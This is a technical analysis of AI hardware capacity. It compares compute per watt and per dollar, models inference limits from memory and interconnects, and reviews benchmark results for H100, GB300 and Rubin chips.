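700,000 × 1,979 teraFLOP/s / 1.1 GW ≈ 1.26 teraFLOP/s per watt,

700,000 × 1,979 teraFLOP/s / $35 billion ≈ 40 gigaFLOP/s per dollar.

If the chips are Amazon's Trainium2, rated at 500 watts, the chip alone provides 2.67 teraFLOP/s per watt. The site as a whole provides 47% of that, in line with Epoch AI's rule that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts of IT power, which Epoch AI's standard multiplier of 1.4 for such sites raises to about 1,320 megawatts for the whole site. At that power, it provides 2.2 teraFLOP/s per watt, which is 54–63% of the chip-level figure if the chips are GB200s and GB300s.

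Both ratios rely on estimates. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It also often estimates a site's power from its chips, or its chips from its power, so the ratio partly reflects the assumption used to convert one into the other.

The dollar comparison for New Carlisle is harder to believe. At about $4,000 per Trainium2, the chips would cost $4.2 billion, only 12% of the site's estimated $35 billion capital cost. That estimate is equivalent to $32 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. It may therefore reflect the cost of Nvidia-based capacity more than what Amazon paid.

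Epoch AI's typical costs fit Nvidia hardware better. A data centre with one gigawatt of server power costs about $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the building, cooling, electrical equipment, land and labour. A gigawatt would run about 533,000 GB300 chips at their rack's rated power. At $43,000 each, the chips cost $23 billion, or 52% of the total. Other computing hardware accounts for about 16% and everything else for 32%. A dollar of total capital spending therefore buys about half as much computing power as a dollar spent on chips alone.

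### The step from the H100 to the GB300

Including the building brings the watt and dollar results closer together. The table takes the rated power per chip, 1,275 watts in an H100 server and 1,875 watts in a GB300 rack, and multiplies it by 1.2 to 1.4, Epoch AI's standard range, to cover the rest of the facility. The capital cost is the estimated price of a complete machine for a very large buyer ($23,700 per H100 and $41,700 per GB300) plus $14 per watt of server power for the site. This cost excludes the network between machines.

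| Dense 8-bit rate per | H100 | GB300 | Ratio | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| facility watt | 1.1–1.3 teraFLOP/s | 1.9–2.2 teraFLOP/s | 1.7 | 20% |
| capital dollar, with building | 48 gigaFLOP/s | 74 gigaFLOP/s | 1.55 | 16% |

The ratio per facility watt matches the ratio per rack watt here because both generations have the same cooling overhead. Moving from an inefficient building to an efficient one would raise the ratio per facility watt to 2.0, and the reverse would lower it to 1.5.

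The gain per dollar is higher with site costs included than the 1.44 for the machines alone, because site costs rise with power and the GB300 needs less power for the same arithmetic. Site costs are about $9 per teraFLOP/s for an H100 and about $5 for a GB300.

### Capacity that is idle, hidden or still in boxes

*AI Chip Sales* counts chips at delivery, before they are installed. If installation takes three months, 24% of the computing power sold by September 2025 was not yet running at the end of that month. A constant delay hardly affects the growth rate, but a shortage of finished buildings would lengthen the delay and make sales a worse guide to working capacity. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips, which matters little while recent sales make up most of the stock.

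Site inventories mostly miss smuggled chips, which sales data do count. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Inventories can also miss small data centres, which are hard to find in satellite images.

For sites that are running, power gives a rough upper limit on activity. Epoch AI finds that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Chips also draw power while they wait for data, so this range does not measure utilisation.

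Pilz and colleagues' supercomputer study found that the largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the performance needed for the largest known training runs, assuming 40% utilisation. The owners may have used the remainder for experiments, for other models or to serve customers, but a chip inventory does not record which.

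## Models of inference capacity built from memory and links

The H100-equivalents in an inventory measure only arithmetic, but running a trained model for users (inference) also takes memory and fast links. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces the Inference Performance Index, which covers all three. By this index, a GB300 chip in its 72-chip rack has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for the work of AI agents, although its dense 8-bit arithmetic rate is only 2.5 times as high. Memory probably explains most of that gap, because a large model takes up so much of an H100 server's memory that little is left for serving users.

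### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model serves a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens in parallel. For each token, they compute keys and values, which are lists of numbers that let the model refer back to that token later, and store them in the KV cache. In the second stage, called decoding, the chips produce the answer one token at a time. For each new token, they must read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and the conversation's whole KV cache from memory again.

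During prefill, a chip uses each weight it reads from memory for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. When a chip decodes for a single user, it uses each weight it reads for just one multiplication and one addition, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Operators therefore decode for many users in a batch, so that one pass through the weights produces a token for each user. Batching helps much less with the KV caches, because each conversation has its own.

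### The roofline rule

The roofline rule estimates which limit applies:

attainable rate = the lower of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte).

The last term is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte that moves to or from memory. An H100 has a dense 8-bit peak of 1,979 teraFLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, so it needs 1,979 / 3.35 ≈ 591 operations per byte to reach its peak. Decoding for one user with 8-bit weights provides two operations per byte, which gives

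3.35 TB/s × 2 = 6.7 teraFLOP/s,

or 0.3% of the peak. A GB300 chip reaches 16 teraFLOP/s on the same task, also 0.3% of its peak. Its advantage is 2.4-fold, the ratio of the two memory bandwidths.

With 100 users in the batch, each byte of weights supports 200 operations. The H100 then reaches 670 teraFLOP/s and the GB300 reaches 1,600, about a third of their peaks. Ignoring KV cache traffic, both chips need around 300 users to reach their peaks.

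Most large models now need far bigger batches than that because they are mixtures of experts. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion per token (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). The tokens in a large batch together use nearly all the experts, so the chips still read almost every weight, but each token uses only 3% of them. Reaching the GB300's peak would therefore take about 10,000 users instead of 300. That is roughly 1,300 users per chip in an eight-chip server but only 142 per chip in a 72-chip rack, where more chips share one copy of the weights.

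### What the links have to carry

When chips share one copy, each holds a few experts and receives tokens for them from all the other chips. Suppose that each token consists of 7,000 one-byte numbers and goes to eight experts in each of 60 layers. A chip then sends 3.4 MB per token, or about 480 MB for 142 tokens. The transfer takes 0.5 milliseconds over NVLink at 900 GB/s and 4.8 milliseconds over a single 100 GB/s network card. These times don't include sending the results back.

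If users expect 50 tokens a second, the whole step has to finish in 20 milliseconds. The outward transfer takes 3% of that time on NVLink and 24% on the network card. Sixty layers with an exchange in each direction also mean 120 short waits per token, which would add 1.2 milliseconds at 10 microseconds each.

The example fits the view of Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, that memory size and memory bandwidth become bottlenecks before links do. Traffic between layers rarely exceeds what a scale-up domain can carry, although Zhao and Liu expect that to change as operators spread larger models over more chips. An operator who spreads a model beyond the domain reaches the link limit much sooner.

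### Room for conversations

Zhao and Liu also find that the roofline rule leaves out memory size. In practice, chips that generate text can fall well short of both their peak arithmetic rate and their peak memory bandwidth, because a batch can't grow once its KV caches have filled the memory. Zhao and Liu therefore add a second measure, the "capacity footprint", which is the memory each request needs, including its share of the weights.

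Agents make this limit more important. An agent that writes software or operates a web browser exchanges many messages with its environment, and each exchange lengthens its context, the text it has to refer back to. A coding agent's context can quickly reach 300,000 tokens and sometimes passes a million. Its KV cache also takes up memory while the agent waits for a program to finish. NVIDIA (2026) lists the caches of idle sessions and redundant copies of weights among the main wastes of a chip's fast memory.

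Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion weights, gives a sense of the quantities. At 4 bits each, which H100s can also store, the weights take up 500 GB. A conversation of 8,000 tokens needs a 280 MB cache, so one of 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 GB. With one copy of the model in each machine, the available room is as follows:

| | H100 server, 8 chips | B300 server, 8 chips | GB300 rack, 72 chips |
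|---|---|---|---|
| Total memory, GB | 640 | 2,304 | 20,736 |
| Left after weights, GB | 140 | 1,804 | 20,236 |
| Left per chip, GB | 17.5 | 226 | 281 |
| Conversations per chip | 3.9 | 50 | 63 |

Memory per chip rose 3.6-fold from the H100 to the GB300, but the memory left for conversations rose 16-fold per chip, because the model's weights take up 78% of the memory in the H100 server and 2% in the GB300 rack.

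Most of this gain comes from putting more hardware in the package. A package with two H100 dies and 160 GB of memory would have 5.6 times as much room per chip as an H100, with both in servers of eight. Raising its memory to 288 GB would multiply the room by another 2.3, and moving from eight chips to 72 would multiply it by another 1.25.

The same effect appears in running systems. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, but when Quilici and colleagues served DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight-chip servers of each kind, the B300 server's memory had room for about 43 million tokens of context, compared with 22 million for the B200 server. The B300 server had 91% of the context it needed in fast memory while handling 384 agent sessions, compared with 73% for the B200 server with only 196 sessions. The rest has to be loaded from slower memory or go through prefill again.

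### From the roofline to an estimate of capacity

A capacity model combines these limits to predict how many tokens a machine can produce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), published in May, six months before the index, used such a model to estimate the output of all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips if every rack served Kimi K2.6. The basic case assumed that each request had 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of answer, and that each user received at least 35 tokens a second.

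The model counts the time for arithmetic and the time for moving data, and takes the longer of the two. This works because a rack can prefill some prompts while it decodes answers to others. For a GB200 rack with B users, the time for a full batch is

time = the longer of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds.

The 869 milliseconds is almost entirely the time it takes to read the weights 1,000 times, once per token of the answer. With 100 users the batch takes 919 milliseconds, and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users it takes 1.3 seconds, and output reaches 667,000 tokens a second. Beyond that point arithmetic is the limit, so adding users only slows everyone down. (The article gives two figures for the arithmetic in decoding. The lower one would move the crossover to nearly 1,100 users.)

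Real machines don't reach these rates. Epoch AI compared the model's predictions with 111 test runs of a closely related model, Kimi K2.5, and fitted three corrections. The chips achieved 65% of their peak arithmetic rate and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, and other delays added 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000, or about 5,600 per chip. That estimate already allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them at once.

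The May model has no separate term for links, so its correction for memory bandwidth also includes time spent moving data between chips. This helps explain why the correction is so large, and it makes the model a poor guide to the difference between a server and a rack. The November index treats communication between chips as a separate factor, alongside arithmetic and memory.

### The step from the H100 to the GB300

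The index includes a comparison that isolates the scale-up domain. A GB300 chip in an NVL72 rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 chip in an eight-chip server. Both are Blackwell Ultra chips with the same dies, so nearly all of the difference comes from having 72 chips in the domain instead of eight. (The server version's slightly lower 8-bit rating accounts for a little of it.)

Dividing the total gain of 25 by the 1.9 from the larger domain leaves a factor of about 13 between an eight-chip H100 server and an eight-chip B300 server. On a logarithmic scale, the larger domain accounts for 20% of the total gain and the change of chip for 80%. Faster 8-bit arithmetic and higher memory bandwidth can't explain a factor of 13, since each improved about 2.5-fold. Running the weights at 4 bits would raise the arithmetic gain to about sevenfold at most. Only the room for conversations rose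 enough, by a factor of 12.9 in the Kimi example. The close match with 13 is partly luck, because a somewhat larger or smaller model would give a very different number.

A 25-fold gain over three years is 192% a year, compared with 36% for 8-bit arithmetic per chip. Changing the denominator does little to close that gap:

| Capacity for agentic work per | Gain, H100 to GB300 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
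| chip | 25 | 192% |
| rated watt, whole server or rack | 17 | 157% |
| dollar, complete machine for a very large buyer | 14 | 142% |

The last two rows divide the index by the growth in rated power per chip (1.47-fold) and in price per chip (1.76-fold). Dividing by watts or dollars corrects for added hardware, but not for a numerator that leaves out memory.

### Changing the model, the context and the speed

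The size of the model matters most. The next table repeats the memory calculation for other sizes:

| Weights, GB | Room per chip, GB300 rack against H100 server | Room per chip, GB300 rack against B300 server |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.04 |
| 500 | 16 | 1.25 |
| 600 | 56 | 1.3 |
| 1,400 | does not fit in the H100 server | 2.4 |

With a small model, the gain is close to the increase in memory per chip, and the rack has almost no advantage over the server. As the weights approach 640 GB, the ratio to the H100 server rises without limit. The model in the last row is about the size of Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion weights stored at 4 bits each. Quilici and colleagues note that even a B200 server is too small for it.

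An operator with H100s can narrow this gap by joining servers over the ordinary network. If four servers share one copy of a 500 GB model, the memory left per H100 rises from 17.5 to 64 GB, and the GB300 rack's advantage falls from 16-fold to 4.4-fold. But traffic between experts then has to cross the slower network. Any figure for the H100 therefore depends on how many servers the operator joins and how well the software hides the delays.

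The speed target changes the comparison between the rack and the B300 server. At a given speed, the chips have a fixed time to read the weights and all the KV caches. Dividing what remains after the weights among the chips gives

cache read per chip = (memory bandwidth × time per token − weights) / number of chips.

For the 500 GB model, the rack's advantage is 1.3-fold at 35 tokens a second, 1.6-fold at 50 and 1.9-fold at 65. A target between 50 and 100 tokens a second could therefore produce Li's factor of 1.9 without any contribution from the links. These speeds assume full use of memory bandwidth and no speculative decoding. The May model instead assumes 30% bandwidth efficiency and a threefold gain from speculative decoding. Using those values would change the speeds by about a tenth, because the two corrections nearly cancel.

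The formula fails at the highest speeds, where it predicts an ever larger advantage for the rack. SemiAnalysis' tests found the opposite, according to a summary on the semiconductor forum SemiWiki. At those speeds, each batch has only a few users, so the work stays within a group of eight chips. Small batches also leave many experts idle, so the chips don't have to read every weight. The rack's advantage is probably greatest at moderate speeds.

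Context length has little effect on these memory ratios, because doubling every conversation's cache halves the number of conversations on both machines. How much of the context is new matters more. In Epoch AI's May model, lengthening the prompt from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens cut the world's output from 20 billion tokens a second to 500 million. Output fell 40-fold for a prompt 16 times as long because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. In the model, every prompt went through prefill in full, which made arithmetic the main limit.

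Agents mostly resend text that the chips have already processed. In the DeepSeek runs that Quilici and colleagues report, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. In agent traffic as a whole, more than 95% of the input can come from the KV cache. At 95%, the median request would have only about 4,400 new tokens but would still need memory for all 88,000. For long documents that the chips have not already processed, the GB300's advantage would move back towards the 2.5-fold gain in 8-bit arithmetic.

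Software can matter more than the size of the domain. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's optimisation system tripled the peak output of B200 chips compared with vLLM, a widely used serving program, and that the tuned B200s beat all comparable published results for the GB300. In the tests by Quilici and colleagues, B200 and B300 servers produced more per dollar than racks on MiniMax M3, a smaller model than DeepSeek V4 Pro, partly because nobody had yet tuned the software for spreading that model over a rack. Racks cost more, so their capacity per chip could still be higher.

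### A fleet of chips with different strengths

Weighting chips by the index also changes the estimated growth of the world's capacity. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so capacity per unit of computing power rose by 77%. On a logarithmic scale, growth in computing power accounts for 63% of the increase in capacity, and a shift to chips with better memory and links accounts for the rest.

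An index with such a wide range gives older chips little weight. In a fleet of one million H100s and 200,000 GB300s, the H100s provide 66% of the 8-bit computing power but only 17% of the agentic capacity.

If the world had owned only H100s at the start of the year, adding enough GB300s to raise computing power 2.6-fold would have raised agentic capacity about 17-fold. The much smaller actual increase implies that the fleet already included many chips with high scores, or that many of the new chips scored well below the GB300. Once Blackwell racks make up most of the stock, growth on the index should move closer to growth in computing power, unless the next generation brings another large improvement in memory or links.

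In May, Epoch AI estimated that inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, the same rate as for arithmetic. Over two years, 3.4-fold annual growth multiplies capacity by 12, and 4.6-fold growth multiplies it by 21. The May estimate held the AI model and context length fixed, and it left out the gain from replacing H100s because it covered only Blackwell chips.

### The case for several measures

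These results are a reason to track a few physical quantities separately, at least arithmetic, memory size, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and the number of chips in a scale-up domain. Forecasters can recombine them when models change, whereas a single index stays weighted for an earlier workload. Epoch AI has done part of this by estimating that the world's memory bandwidth grows 4.1-fold a year. That would be a 69-fold rise over three years, compared with 39-fold for arithmetic.

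Forecasters and regulators use more than one measure. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI development, measures the world's AI compute in H100-equivalents but uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI research agents could run. The 2026 US rule on chip exports to China sets separate limits for total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth. Neither the forecast nor the rule accounts for domain size, although a larger domain alone nearly doubles capacity per chip in Li's comparison of racks and servers.

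Chips that keep the model in on-chip memory are hard to place on any of these scales. Cerebras' WSE-3 is a single 46,225 mm² piece of silicon, about 54 times the lithography limit, with 44 GB of on-chip memory and 21,000 TB/s of memory bandwidth. It has the bandwidth of more than 2,600 GB300 chips but about half the memory of one H100. Twelve WSE-3s could hold the 500 GB model with room for six conversations of 128,000 tokens, compared with 31 in one H100 server.

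Buyers choose such chips for a different purpose. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* explain that systems from Cerebras and Groq give each user very fast responses but produce less total output, a tradeoff that suits live voice conversations. An index with a modest speed target doesn't reflect that extra speed, while a very high target could exclude most other hardware. Zhao and Liu's framework doesn't resolve this problem, because it counts only memory outside the compute die.

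In the comments on the LessWrong post *the case for fine grained tracking of compute for ai*, one contributor proposed a common measure based on how much information any hardware can move and process. The contributor argued that on-chip memory changes the location, size and speed of the memory but not how to account for it. They accepted that how an operator deploys a chip affects how close it comes to its theoretical limit. A forecast of usable compute would still need to specify a workload and speed target, which the common measure was meant to avoid.

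Specialised chips are also hard to rate individually. Nvidia has announced the Rubin CPX, a chip designed for prefill, and Zhao and Liu expect systems to combine several kinds of chip, each with its own balance of arithmetic and memory. A prefill chip would score poorly if it had to serve agents on its own, but it could free other chips to be used only for decoding, a benefit that would appear only in a rating of the whole system.

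## Benchmarks of running systems

Benchmarks time real work, so their results include the effects of memory, links and software, which specification sheets leave out and forecasters otherwise have to estimate. In SemiAnalysis' tests, a GB300 chip produces 12 to 36 times as many tokens a second as an H100, depending on how quickly each user needs an answer. Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast per chip as the GB300, but Nvidia reports gains of 10 to 30 times per watt for AI agents.

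### What the benchmarks run, and who runs them

The industry consortium MLCommons publishes the MLPerf benchmarks. Companies test their own systems under common rules, and other members review the results. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* page, the training benchmark measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a target quality. Training times vary, so each company repeats the test, discards the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest. The average is still uncertain by roughly 5% for most tasks.

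MLPerf Endpoints is an inference benchmark in which a test program sends requests to a system over a standard interface, as a customer's software would. MLCommons (2026) publishes the system's output at several levels of load. Version 1.0, from November 2026, uses coding and office agents. NVIDIA (2026) reports that their median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to 200,000 by the 300th. The benchmark also compares the agents' tool calls with reference values, to catch systems that gain speed by giving worse answers.

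SemiAnalysis runs the InferenceX benchmark on about 1,000 chips and publishes the code. The original tests use random text, typically with 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of answer, and never reuse a KV cache between requests. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) therefore treats the results as a minimum for real services. AgentX, a newer part of the benchmark, replays 393 recorded sessions of the coding agent Claude Code with their original timing. Nvidia and AMD provide hardware and help tune the settings, so the results partly reflect how much engineering time each company puts in.

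AgentPerf, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how many coding agents a system can support at once instead of counting tokens. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) explains that the test doubles the number of agents until the system misses a speed target, then searches for the highest number it can sustain. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the loosest target is 20 tokens a second per agent, with the first token within 10 seconds, and the strictest is 180 tokens a second, with the first token within 3 seconds.

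The main AgentPerf result is agents per megawatt of measured power. Blackwell systems led the first results in June 2026, with a large gain over Hopper, and racks did better than single servers. Nvidia tuned the B300 and GB300 systems itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the Hopper system, which may have widened the gap. But AgentPerf counts only the power of the AI chips and their memory, which leaves out 45% of an H100 server's rated power and only 25% of a GB300 rack's. If measured power follows the same pattern, the GB300's gain per megawatt is about a quarter lower than it would be for whole machines.

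### Total output against speed per user

An operator can raise total output by using larger batches, but every user then waits longer for the next token. Benchmarks therefore report a curve, with tokens per second per user on one axis and tokens per second per chip on the other.

A chip's total throughput can fall steeply as the speed for each user rises. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison*, a GB300 chip handles 82,770 tokens a second on AgentX when each user gets 103 tokens a second, but only 6,029 when each user gets 234. Raising the speed 2.3-fold thus cuts total throughput by a factor of 14. The throughput figures apparently include input tokens, most of which agents resend from earlier turns.

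Two systems' curves usually have different shapes, so the ratio between them changes with speed. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1* comparison of B300 servers and GB300 racks is a good example because both use Blackwell Ultra chips:

| Speed per user, tokens a second | Cost per million tokens, B300 server | Cost per million tokens, GB300 rack | Rack's output per dollar relative to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
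| 95 | $0.080 | $0.052 | 1.5 |
| 167 | $0.366 | $0.135 | 2.7 |
| 240 | $0.651 | $0.667 | 0.98 |

The two chips cost nearly the same per hour, so the per-chip ratios are almost identical to those in the last column. Li's modelled factor of 1.9 for the larger scale-up domain is within the measured range. At 240 tokens a second, each system serves only 20 to 30 users at a time, so the larger domain no longer helps.

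Ratios can also become very large close to the slower system's top speed. Suppose that producing the next token for a batch of B users takes a fixed time a, plus a time b for each user:

time per token = a + b × B.

At a speed of s tokens a second per user, the time per token is 1/s, which leaves room for (1/s − a)/b users. Total output is the number of users times s, or

total output = (1 − a × s) / b.

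The machine's top speed is 1/a, and x = a × s is the target as a fraction of that top speed. If a new machine is k times as fast in every respect, it divides both a and b by k, and its output relative to the old machine is

(k − x) / (1 − x).

With k = 2, the ratio is close to 2 at low speeds, 3 at half the old machine's top speed, 11 at 90% of it and 34 at 97%. Above that top speed the ratio is undefined, because the old machine can't run that fast. Real systems are more complicated, but a twofold improvement in hardware can still look like a tenfold or thirtyfold gain if the tester chooses a speed near the old machine's limit.

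### The step from the H100 to the GB300

SemiAnalysis compares the two chips directly on DeepSeek R1, with 8-bit weights and the 8,000-token prompt:

| Speed per user, tokens a second | H100, tokens a second per chip | GB300, tokens a second per chip | Gain per chip | Gain per megawatt | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 740 | 8,703 | 12 | 7.6 | 6 |
| 71 | 281 | 7,167 | 26 | 17 | 13 |
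| 97 | 154 | 5,528 | 36 | 23 | 18 |

SemiAnalysis counts 1.37 kilowatts per H100 and 2.12 per GB300, including each chip's share of other equipment. The dollar column uses a very large owner's hourly costs, $1.17 for the H100 and $2.31 for the GB300. Over three years, the gains at 71 tokens a second equal annual growth of 194% per chip, 155% per megawatt and 134% per dollar. At 45 tokens a second, the rates are 127%, 97% and 81%.

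The middle row nearly matches the modelled gains of 25 per chip, 17 per watt and 14 per dollar. Some of this agreement is luck. Li's index describes agents with long contexts that systems can keep in memory, while this test uses short prompts and processes each one from scratch. The measured gain per chip would also have been well below 25 at 45 tokens a second and well above it at 97.

The H200 results better support the idea that memory explains most of the gain. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100 but more memory. SemiAnalysis measured 779 tokens a second per H200 when serving each user at 94 tokens a second, five times the H100's output at nearly the same speed. DeepSeek R1's weights take up about 670 GB at 8 bits, more than the 640 GB in an eight-chip H100 server, so an operator has to spread the model over several servers and send traffic across the slower network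 between them. An H200 server can hold the whole model. The GB300's gain over the H200 is only 6.6-fold at 57 tokens a second per user and 7.3-fold at 94.

Other tests give gains both above and below these:

- Patel and colleagues found that the GB300 produced up to 65 times as many tokens per chip as the H100 with 8-bit numbers on both, and up to 100 times as many with 4-bit numbers on the GB300. The 100-fold gain was at 116 tokens a second.
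- On AgentX, Quilici and colleagues found that B300 servers using 4-bit numbers gave 12 times as much performance per dollar as H100s on Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights.
- NVIDIA cites InferenceX results for the GB300 of up to 10 times Hopper's performance per watt on Kimi K2.6 and up to 20 times on another model, GLM5.1.
- Bacudo (2026), in *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs*, reports a figure from Nvidia, also based on InferenceX, of up to 50 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt.

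"Up to" means the best point on a curve, so these figures are useful as upper limits but not as averages.

Many operators use separate groups of chips for prefill and decoding, and SemiAnalysis warns that some of its per-chip, power and cost figures for such systems count only one group. According to doubleAI, this makes published GB300 results 1.4 to 2.5 times as high as they would be with every chip counted. If the error affected only the GB300 figures in the table, the 26-fold gain would fall to between 10 and 18. The H100 systems in Patel and colleagues' comparison also used separate groups, so part of the error should cancel there.

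### Twofold in training, thirtyfold for agents

The gap between benchmarks is even wider for the step from the GB300 to Rubin:

| Test | Work | Speed per user, tokens a second | Rubin's gain over the GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Training v6.1 | training seven models | none | 1.4–2 per chip |
| MLPerf Inference v6.1 | DeepSeek R1 | probably none | 1.75–1.95 per chip |
| MLPerf Endpoints v1.0 | agents using Kimi K3 | at least 50 | 11 per kilowatt, 28 per chip |
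| Nvidia's test with AgentX sessions | agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 160 | up to 30 per megawatt |

Nvidia measured its own products in the training, Endpoints and AgentX tests. MLCommons has verified the GB300's Endpoints result, but Rubin's is provisional. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the AgentX figures when Nvidia published them in August 2026.

For training, NVIDIA (2026) reports that 1,024 Rubin chips took 4.14 minutes to train DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, while the same number of GB300 chips took 8.03 minutes, a 1.94-fold gain. On the other six tasks, which include image generation and product recommendation, the gain was 1.4- to 1.6-fold. By the estimates given earlier, a Rubin rack's rated power is 1.3 to 1.9 times a GB300 rack's, so even the largest training gain is only 1.0- to 1.5-fold per rated watt.

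Inference without a demanding speed target gives a similar result. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that Rubin was 95% faster than the GB300. In Nvidia's results table for DeepSeek R1, 72 Rubin chips produce 1.18 million tokens a second and 288 GB300 chips produce 2.71 million, which makes Rubin 1.75 times as fast per chip. The GB300 figure is close to Nvidia's result in the previous round's offline test, which has no speed target.

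The Endpoints result looks very different because the GB300 was almost empty. NVIDIA lists these runs:

| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens a second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens a second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Time to first token, slowest 10% of requests | over 4.7 seconds | over 2.3 seconds |
| Power, kW | 100.9 | 60 |

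Each Rubin chip handled 32 requests at a time, while each GB300 chip handled one. The GB300 was probably close to the top speed it could reach on such a large model with the software used, and near that limit a small gain in speed lets a chip serve many more users. Memory size can't explain the difference, because both chips have 288 GB.

The rules for comparison may also have enlarged the gap. MLCommons joins its measured points with steps instead of sloping lines, so its charts show only measured performance. The GB300's output at a minimum of 50 tokens a second is therefore the output measured in its run at 56.2. A GB300 run nearer to 50 would probably have served more users.

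The power figures also need care. At 60 kilowatts, each GB300 accounts for 1.25 kilowatts, which is less than the chip's own rating of 1.4 kilowatts. Each Rubin accounts for 3.15 kilowatts, well above its chip rating. Nvidia calls these figures "operating power" in one place and provisioned power in another. If the GB300 were counted at its rack's rated power of 1.875 kilowatts per chip, Rubin's gain per kilowatt would rise from 11 to 17.

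*Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports the largest gains, up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt and up to 35 times lower cost per token. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput* reports that the 30-fold comparison was made at around 160 tokens a second per user, on a chart where Blackwell stayed below 180 and Rubin reached about 280. If Blackwell's top speed was 180, the formula gives a 10-fold gain per chip for a machine twice as fast. At 3.5 times as fast, which is Rubin's advantage in 8-bit arithmetic, the gain is 24-fold. Both gains would be smaller per megawatt because Rubin uses more power. The rest of the 30-fold gain would have to come from software or from a Blackwell top speed closer to 160.

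Software was certainly part of what limited Blackwell's speed per user. SemiAnalysis' comparison page now lists GB300 results for DeepSeek V4 Pro at 234 tokens a second, far beyond the end of the curve in Nvidia's August chart, although the two sources may define speed per user differently.

Training has no such speed limit because no user is waiting for the next token. The operator can choose a batch size that keeps the chips busy, so the gain stays close to the hardware improvement. Using the Endpoints ratio to forecast training capacity would overstate Rubin's benefit many times over.

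### Rankings by chip, megawatt and dollar

Even when the model and the speed are fixed, the best system can depend on whether output is measured per chip, per megawatt or per dollar. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T* comparison, at 64 tokens a second per user, the GB300 produces 11% more tokens per chip than the GB200. But the GB200 produces 2% more tokens per megawatt, and each token costs 12% more on the GB300. The same pattern holds at 103 and 141 tokens a second. A buyer with room for a fixed number of chips should prefer the GB300, while one with a fixed budget or power supply should prefer the GB200.

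A different model can reverse the result. On DeepSeek R1 at 162 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis puts the GB300 ahead of the GB200 by 29% per chip, 13% per megawatt and 4% per dollar. At 93 and 231 tokens a second, the GB200 leads again per megawatt and per dollar.

Price differences matter more between companies. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 on a model with 744 billion weights. Nearly all of that advantage came from Trainium3's lower hourly cost ($1.05 against $2.31), since its performance was only 4% higher. Trainium3's peak 8-bit rate is about half the GB300's, so peak arithmetic was a poor guide to either result. But the GB300 began its answers much sooner, with nine out of ten requests getting a first token within 1.8 seconds, compared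 with 4.5 seconds on Trainium3.

How Google's TPU v7 (Ironwood) ranks per dollar depends on the number format. In *The Iron(wood) Throne*, Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) found that on GLM-5.2 it delivered 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200, the B300 and AMD's MI355X when all used 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's chips were still ahead with 4-bit numbers, though with some loss of accuracy. On Qwen3.5, the TPU using 8-bit numbers had 1.64 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's first GB300 submission in response, which used 4-bit numbers, across most of the curve. These figures use costs for outside customers, and Google's own costs are presumably lower.

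### Faster software on the same chips

Software can change a chip's output by as much as a new generation does. In a November 2026 result from doubleAI, retuned B200s beat published GB300 systems. At 64 to 256 simultaneous agent sessions, the company's software came within about 10% of its estimate of a B200's maximum output. The standard vLLM software crashed at 512 sessions.

doubleAI compared only systems of up to four chips, so its result provides little evidence about the benefit of a 72-chip domain. The GB300 systems ran ordinary published software and might have improved as much with the same optimisation. doubleAI develops the optimisation system, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Even so, a comparison of the B200 and the GB300 based on the published runs would have measured software as well as hardware.

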